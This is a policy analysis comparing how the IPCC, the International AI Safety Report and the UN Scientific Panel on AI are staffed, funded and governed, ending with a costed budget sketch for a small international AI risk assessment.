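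In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden still found it unclear whether governments filter the content. The resolution and the members' statement make direct editing unlikely, but neither would reveal informal pressure. Tucker and colleagues also noted that the report includes no declarations of interest by individual members. The IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential too, but a standing committee reviews them.

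### Who works for the UN panel

The preliminary report lists 21 people in the UN panel's secretariat, slightly more than the 17 staff and two junior officers in the IPCC's. But many of the 21 have other jobs in the UN system, and the list does not show how much time each spent on the panel's work.

| Role | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | ODET |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
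| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting support | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO, ITU, the UN human rights office and two other UN bodies |

The three editing and drafting staff do the work closest to that of an IPCC technical support unit. The United Nations University, a research body, employs them and oversees them on administrative matters, but they answer to the UN panel's members on the substance and wording of reports.

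The coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, is also the Secretary-General's envoy on technology and heads an office that does its own policy work. Tucker and colleagues wanted a clearer separation between that office and the scientific work.

The members come from universities, companies, civil society and government, so many, like Bengio at the Université de Montréal, have an employer that could be covering their time. It is unclear whether the UN pays them anything beyond expenses.

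### Who pays for the UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel without giving it its own budget. Resolution 79/325 asks the Secretary-General to provide support "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. One use it mentions for the money is travel support for people from developing countries, which is also the main purpose of the IPCC's Trust Fund.

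Existing resources were not enough for the UN panel's work. The preliminary report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the report does not disclose the amounts, any conditions or the split between cash and in-kind support. The resolution says only that voluntary contributions should be public, so a list of names may satisfy it, but readers cannot tell from the list which donor the panel depends on most.

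Reporters had raised the funding problem before the work began. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a South African journalist asked Guterres how a UN that was running out of money could support a new body. Guterres expected to find "a lot of possibilities" for funding and said member states had to pay their dues, but he gave no figure. When another reporter asked why he was confident that the United States would pay, he replied that obligations had to be met.

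The nearest thing to an official cost estimate for the UN panel covers all of ODET. In *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions examined a proposal to give the office USD 2.69 million from the UN's regular budget for 2025 and USD 3.44 million for 2026. It supported moving six existing posts onto that budget but advised against ten new ones. The report has no separate figure for the panel, which the Assembly created eight months later. Even the larger sum, for an office with many other duties, is less than half of what the IPCC's Trust Fund spent in 2025.

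ODET's predecessor relied on donations, which totalled USD 5.27 million between January 2021 and November 2024, or about USD 1.35 million a year. The European Union gave 34 per cent of this and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave 28 per cent. The UN's technology office has received far more foundation money than the IPCC's fund ever has.

Spain may be the UN panel's largest backer. In May 2025 its cabinet approved EUR 3 million for a section of ODET in the Valencia region, according to the Spanish government's *The Government establishes in the Valencian Community a United Nations division* (2025). The announcement lists the future panel among the initiatives the money would support. The grant is about as large as ODET's entire proposed regular budget for 2026, but it also supports work unrelated to the panel.

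### The three assessments compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cash | Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments; hosts usually pay for technical support units directly | UK government provides the secretariat; total cost unclear | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, amounts not given; UN bodies supply staff |
| Who pays the experts | Their employers | Unclear for the writers; some advisers hold government or university posts | Unclear; many members have outside employers |
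| Who runs the drafting | Lead authors, with a technical support unit for each working group | The chair and lead writers, with the UK secretariat | The 40 members, with three drafting staff from the United Nations University |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summaries | None; governments' nominees advise the chair | None in the founding resolution |
| Time per report | About four years for a working group's volume | 13 to 14 months for a full report | About three months for the preliminary report; yearly from 2027 |
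| Dependence on largest funder | United States gave 45% in 2016; the largest donor from 2018 to 2024, the EU, gave 14% | High, because the UK provides the secretariat | Impossible to calculate without the amounts |

### What the founders took from the IPCC

The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that the International AI Safety Report "is inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change". Like the IPCC, it assesses published research, involves experts nominated by many governments and endorses no particular policy. Its founders did not adopt the IPCC's plenary of governments or its hundreds of authors. The first objective in the British rules is an "up-to-date" understanding of AI safety, which a six- or seven-year cycle like the IPCC's could not provide.

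The preliminary UN report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double between seven and twelve times in the four years Working Group I took to produce its last volume.

The UN panel's founders copied more of the IPCC's structure. Resolution 79/325 calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is nearly the IPCC's own wording. It requires a balance of regions and genders, and one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, as the IPCC's working groups usually have. The panel also relies on voluntary contributions and staff from other UN bodies.

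The UN panel, however, lacks much of the IPCC's procedure. The resolution does not require outside experts or governments to review drafts, although the panel may consult experts informally and plans to do so more widely for later reports. Tucker and colleagues also asked the panel to state its confidence in each finding using defined terms, as IPCC authors do.

Guterres gave two reasons for the design, though he did not present them as criticisms of the IPCC. He said that AI was "moving at the speed of light", so the members would work "on a fast track", and that governments needed a scientific body that served no country's interests. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN panel's members can choose the subjects of their own briefs, whereas governments help to define the questions for the IPCC and IPBES.

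Governments keep control over whether the UN panel continues. The General Assembly appoints the panel's members and, under the resolution, may reconsider its terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The panel should have published its first comprehensive report by then.

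## Whether the IPCC's funding model would suit AI risk assessments

Researchers and technology executives have been proposing an "IPCC for AI" since 2023, usually with more detail about who should write the reports than who should pay for them. The IPCC can run on little cash because of four conditions that are harder to find in AI: employers donate experts' time, the evidence comes from research already funded from other budgets, authors have years to write, and some governments want to host the staff.

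### The proposals

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI ("frontier AI" means the most capable systems). They warned that little research existed on the risks of such systems, so the commission might have to run conferences and publish research agendas to attract scientists. They added that AI had no equivalent of established climate science to shield the experts from political interests. They doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build consensus, and thought less formal advisory panels might cope better with the pace of change.

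That October, in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) suggested a body that would recruit from companies, universities, governments and civil society. Their group included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They wanted a stable funding base that would allow "complete analytic independence", but left the source of the money for later discussion.

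Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argued that no single institution could handle the whole task of assessing AI's risks, and recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, with resources committed for the long term and a permanent host to serve as their secretariat.

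The UN panel that governments created in 2025 combines features that Pouget and colleagues wanted to keep separate. Its scientists control the text of its yearly reports, but it is part of the UN and covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states.

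Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) set out the most detailed staffing plan in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written while governments were negotiating that panel. They proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups of the same size, about 75 to 100 people in total. Each working group would have an organisation with its own staff as vice-chair. They suggested the UK's AI safety institute for the group on capabilities and risks, and UN bodies for the other three. This arrangement resembles the IPCC's technical support units, except that the organisation would also help to lead the group.

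Two other proposals would use existing organisations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a recommendation from Oxford researchers that national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, jointly write a report once or twice a year. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, build that consensus. NeurIPS could start with a working group, debates and surveys, which would cost little. It depends heavily on AI industry money, but Bommasani thinks it could manage this problem the way it handles conflicts of interest in paper reviews.

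### Experts who work for the companies

A university that lends a climate scientist to the IPCC gains prestige and has little at stake in the findings. An AI company that lent an expert to an AI risk assessment would also gain, partly because the expert could influence how its products were assessed. Yet the people who know most about the newest models often work for the companies that build them.

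Morse and colleagues would bar current employees of companies and governments from the main committee, along with consultants who earn significant sums from either. Former employees could join. Each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry, or 15 to 20 per cent of its members. Companies would otherwise contribute through an advisory council, which could add footnotes to the yearly report by unanimous agreement.

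Excluding government employees would remove a source of free labour that the IPCC has relied on heavily. The rule would also keep the staff of AI safety institutes off the main committee, even though Morse and colleagues want one of those institutes to help lead a working group.

Disclosure rules, like the UN panel's, keep more experts available, but they only reveal conflicts of interest. University experts are the closest match to the IPCC's authors, but there may be too few of them, and they often cannot see what company researchers see. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts said that people with deep knowledge of both a field of risk and AI development were especially rare.

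Paid staff avoid the conflict of interest if the money comes from a neutral source, but an assessment would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. The workshop's participants added that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it, which would also exclude some contractors.

A workable team would probably have university experts in charge, a small paid staff to draft the text, and company experts either limited to a minority of the team or serving as reviewers. It would cost more than the IPCC's arrangement because the drafting staff would need salaries, and some universities might want payment for their experts' time.

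### Evidence that companies hold

Most of the evidence the IPCC's authors use is already public. AI companies pay for a great deal of research on their own systems but keep much of it private. Pouget and colleagues note that companies may hold back data such as test results, figures on how people use the models, and observed effects. The first International AI Safety Report had no way to use proprietary or classified data.

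Even published AI research takes more effort to assess than climate research, because AI researchers often release important findings without waiting for peer review. The assessment's own experts therefore have to do some of the checking that journals do for the IPCC.

Assessors could fill some gaps by testing models themselves. In the cheapest tests, they would ask a model questions and examine its answers, as an ordinary user would. Deeper tests need access to the model's inner workings. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation that public bodies with security clearances run these deeper tests for the most serious risks. An international panel would struggle to get such access in several countries at once.

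National safety institutes are better placed to do this work. By early 2025 the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If institutes published more of their results, an international assessment could draw on them as the IPCC draws on climate studies, and the institutes' governments would pay for the staff and computing. The assessment would then depend on what a few governments chose to test and publish.

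Pouget and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that would collect company data, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. Jackson and colleagues report a similar idea, based on a NASA system through which the aviation industry shares safety information without going directly to the regulator. Either intermediary would need its own staff, and companies wouldn't give it damaging information without a legal duty or some protection from liability.

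More testing would not be enough to estimate risk, because most tests measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, and risk also depends on how attackers, defenders and ordinary users behave. Jackson and colleagues explain that researchers often fill this gap by asking experts for probabilities in a structured way, which is slow and expensive. They also report that the workshop's participants worried that AI testing and risk modelling both have too few resources to keep up.

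### What faster reports would cost

IPCC authors can fit the work around their jobs because each volume takes years. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls the UN panel's task of assessing AI every year "monumental". Morse and colleagues proposed an even faster schedule, with reports from each working group every six months and meetings every two weeks. They expected the workload to make some experts leave early, which was one reason they proposed giving each group an organisation with permanent staff.

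Workshop participants thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger updates to risk models. Updating on a fixed schedule can leave a risk model out of date during rapid change and waste work when little has happened. But unscheduled updates are difficult for volunteers, who may not be free when the evidence arrives.

If six paid writers, advised by outside experts, spent eight months of the year on an annual report and two months on each of two short updates, their time would cost CHF 900,000 a year. This assumes CHF 150,000 a year for each writer, including benefits, and comes to CHF 600,000 for the report and CHF 150,000 for each update. The IPCC's authors do the equivalent work at their employers' expense.

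This plan leaves no time for surprises. A third update would either cost CHF 150,000 in extra staff or delay the annual report by about two months. The plan also assumes a small team. Bommasani says the first full International AI Safety Report took many months of work by more than a hundred people, including dedicated administrative staff.

### Few governments could host the staff

According to Scholefield and colleagues, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or similar bodies by early 2025. China had no official national institute, but five Chinese institutions together did comparable work. Most other countries would struggle to provide a unit that could check claims about the newest models.

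Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for the yearly report. In their table, "robust" means able to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

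The network could share the cost among its members, but some institutes might have to move staff away from testing. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, already produces yearly expert reports. The International Science Council, which coordinates scientific bodies around the world, has fewer political ties but often raises money project by project.

The network's "strong" rating for robustness may now be too high. It dates from August 2024, before the United States objected to the UN panel and before the 2026 International AI Safety Report appeared without listing an American nominee.

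A second office in a developing country would widen participation, as it does in the IPCC's working groups. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American think tank AEI, quotes a World Economic Forum finding that 118 countries belong to no significant international AI governance initiative. Only seven countries, all developed, belong to every such initiative. But the IPCC's office in Malaysia relies mostly on other governments' money, and a similar AI office would probably need the same help.

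### Reducing the funding risks

An AI assessment could avoid depending on one donor by limiting each donor to a quarter of the assessment's income, but it would then have to turn money away. In 2016 the IPCC's other donors gave CHF 2.42 million, so under this limit the United States could have given only CHF 0.81 million instead of the CHF 1.96 million it gave. The fund would have lost CHF 1.16 million in a year when it was already in deficit.

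The assessment could instead put the excess into a reserve, though other donors may feel less need to pay if the reserve is large. A cap on cash contributions would also not limit the International AI Safety Report's reliance on the British government, which mainly supports it by supplying staff.

Reliance on voluntary payments is harder to fix. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), founded in 1955, draws on the UN's regular budget, which members have to fund. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, conclude that this arrangement has kept UNSCEAR stable but limited its size, while the biodiversity platform IPBES has to raise money constantly for its trust fund. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the AI panel.

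A body with compulsory funding from the UN's regular budget may also run short of money when the UN does, even if every government likes its reports. A reasonable compromise would be to pay a few permanent staff from the regular budget and fund travel and extra studies with voluntary contributions. AI companies could afford to pay for everything, but their money would raise the same conflict of interest as their experts do.

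Consensus lets a few governments block a budget, as the IPCC found in 2026. Morse and colleagues propose a council of 40 governments that would seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority. A government that lost the vote could still stop paying if its contribution was voluntary.

Another remedy is to let the previous year's budget continue automatically until governments agree on a new one. This would keep staff and meetings funded during a dispute, but it would favour governments that were content with the old budget. AI changes quickly, so a budget frozen for two years could leave an assessment unable to study the newest risks.

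### The case for government ownership

An assessment that governments control is slow and expensive, but its findings may have more influence. The IPCC's member governments approve every line of its summaries, so they cannot easily dismiss the findings later. Bommasani cites research that found an approved summary has a "perceived binding force" in the UN climate talks, where governments are not supposed to reopen its content. Pouget and colleagues add that the approval process builds relationships among officials, many of whom take part in other negotiations.

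Good science may not be enough to persuade governments to accept an assessment. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008. It criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected it. Velasco and colleagues infer from this that an assessment has to address economic interests, which are very large in AI, as well as technical questions.

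The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked the idea of a body modeled on the IPCC that would compare several independently built risk models and present one overall view. But they thought consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk. They also said its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections.

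The pressure could be worse in AI because developers and their governments have strong commercial and strategic reasons to present the risks as small. The workshop's participants expected a small specialist body to be more effective but thought it might struggle to win trust or get the information it needed.

Consensus also works worst where experts disagree most. Bommasani notes that seeking agreement can exclude extreme possibilities from a report, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A line-by-line process could therefore produce a text that is authoritative on jobs or access to AI but barely covers the dangers that led many people to call for an assessment.

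An assessment can involve governments without giving each of them a veto. Governments review UNSCEAR's drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly later acknowledges its reports in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and UNSCEAR avoids economic questions. Under Morse and colleagues' plan, a government that disagreed with the yearly report could add a footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds vote.

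The argument for government ownership is strongest for findings that a treaty would rest on, because those need broad acceptance and change slowly. It is much weaker for a warning about a new model, which could be out of date before 195 governments finished approving it. Pouget and colleagues' two reports would serve both purposes but would require running two processes.

### A costed sketch

The sketch below estimates the cost of a small assessment that produces one annual report and two updates a year. It assumes that employers donate the time of 40 experts, the same number as on the UN panel. The experts meet in person twice a year, and half of them need travel funding. A council of 40 governments discusses the report but does not approve it line by line, and half of its members also need travel funding.

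The IPCC's standard rates supply the cost of travel and meetings. "Assumed" marks every figure or choice that does not come from the IPCC.

| Item | Calculation | CHF a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two expert meetings | 40 supported journeys × CHF 4,680 | 187,200 | IPCC rate, including 17% for meeting costs; number of journeys assumed |
| One two-day council session | 20 supported journeys × CHF 4,000, plus 2 days × CHF 30,000 | 140,000 | IPCC rates for travel and Bureau sessions; size and length assumed |
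| Secretariat | 4 people × CHF 150,000 | 600,000 | Assumed |
| Writers | 6 people × CHF 150,000 | 900,000 | Assumed |
| Offices and services | 10 people × CHF 30,000 | 300,000 | WMO's charges to the IPCC plus the value of its offices, divided by 17 staff; same cost per person assumed |
| Editing and translation | Fixed sum | 100,000 | Assumed; equal to the IPCC's 2026 budget for publications and translations |
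| Total | | 2,227,200 | |

The next table changes the assumptions about who pays for staff, experts and evidence.

| Version | Change, CHF | Total, CHF million a year |
|---|---|---|
| A host government supplies the writers and offices | −1,200,000 | 1.0 |
| The assessment pays its own staff, as above | – | 2.2 |
| It also pays employers for a fifth of each expert's working year | +880,000 | 3.1 |
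| It also runs a small testing team | +2,000,000 | 5.1 |

The estimated payment to employers is based on an assumed average salary cost of CHF 110,000 across rich and poor countries. The estimate for the testing team includes five engineers at CHF 250,000 each, CHF 150,000 for their offices and services, and CHF 600,000 for computing and access to models.

The cheapest version is closest to the IPCC's arrangement and costs less than half as much as the version with paid staff. It also depends most on one government. The most expensive version would still cost about a quarter less than the IPCC's Trust Fund spent in 2025.

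A four-day session for line-by-line approval, on the IPCC's scale and with 120 supported journeys, would cost CHF 760,000, compared with CHF 140,000 for the council it would replace. This would raise the total cost of the version with paid staff by 28 per cent, not counting the experts' time at the session.

Travel makes up 11 per cent of the budget in the sketch's version with paid staff, compared with half of the IPCC's approved budget for 2026. The standard travel rate is probably too high, since 91 supported journeys to an author meeting in Toulouse in 2019 cost about CHF 2,950 each, according to the IPCC's *Financial implications and estimated associated travel-related greenhouse gas emissions* (2025). Using that price for the sketch's 60 journeys would save only about CHF 63,000.

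Salaries affect the total far more. Paying the ten staff CHF 200,000 each instead of CHF 150,000 would add CHF 500,000. The testing budget is the least certain part, because it depends on how many models the team examines, how deeply it tests them and whether companies give it free access.
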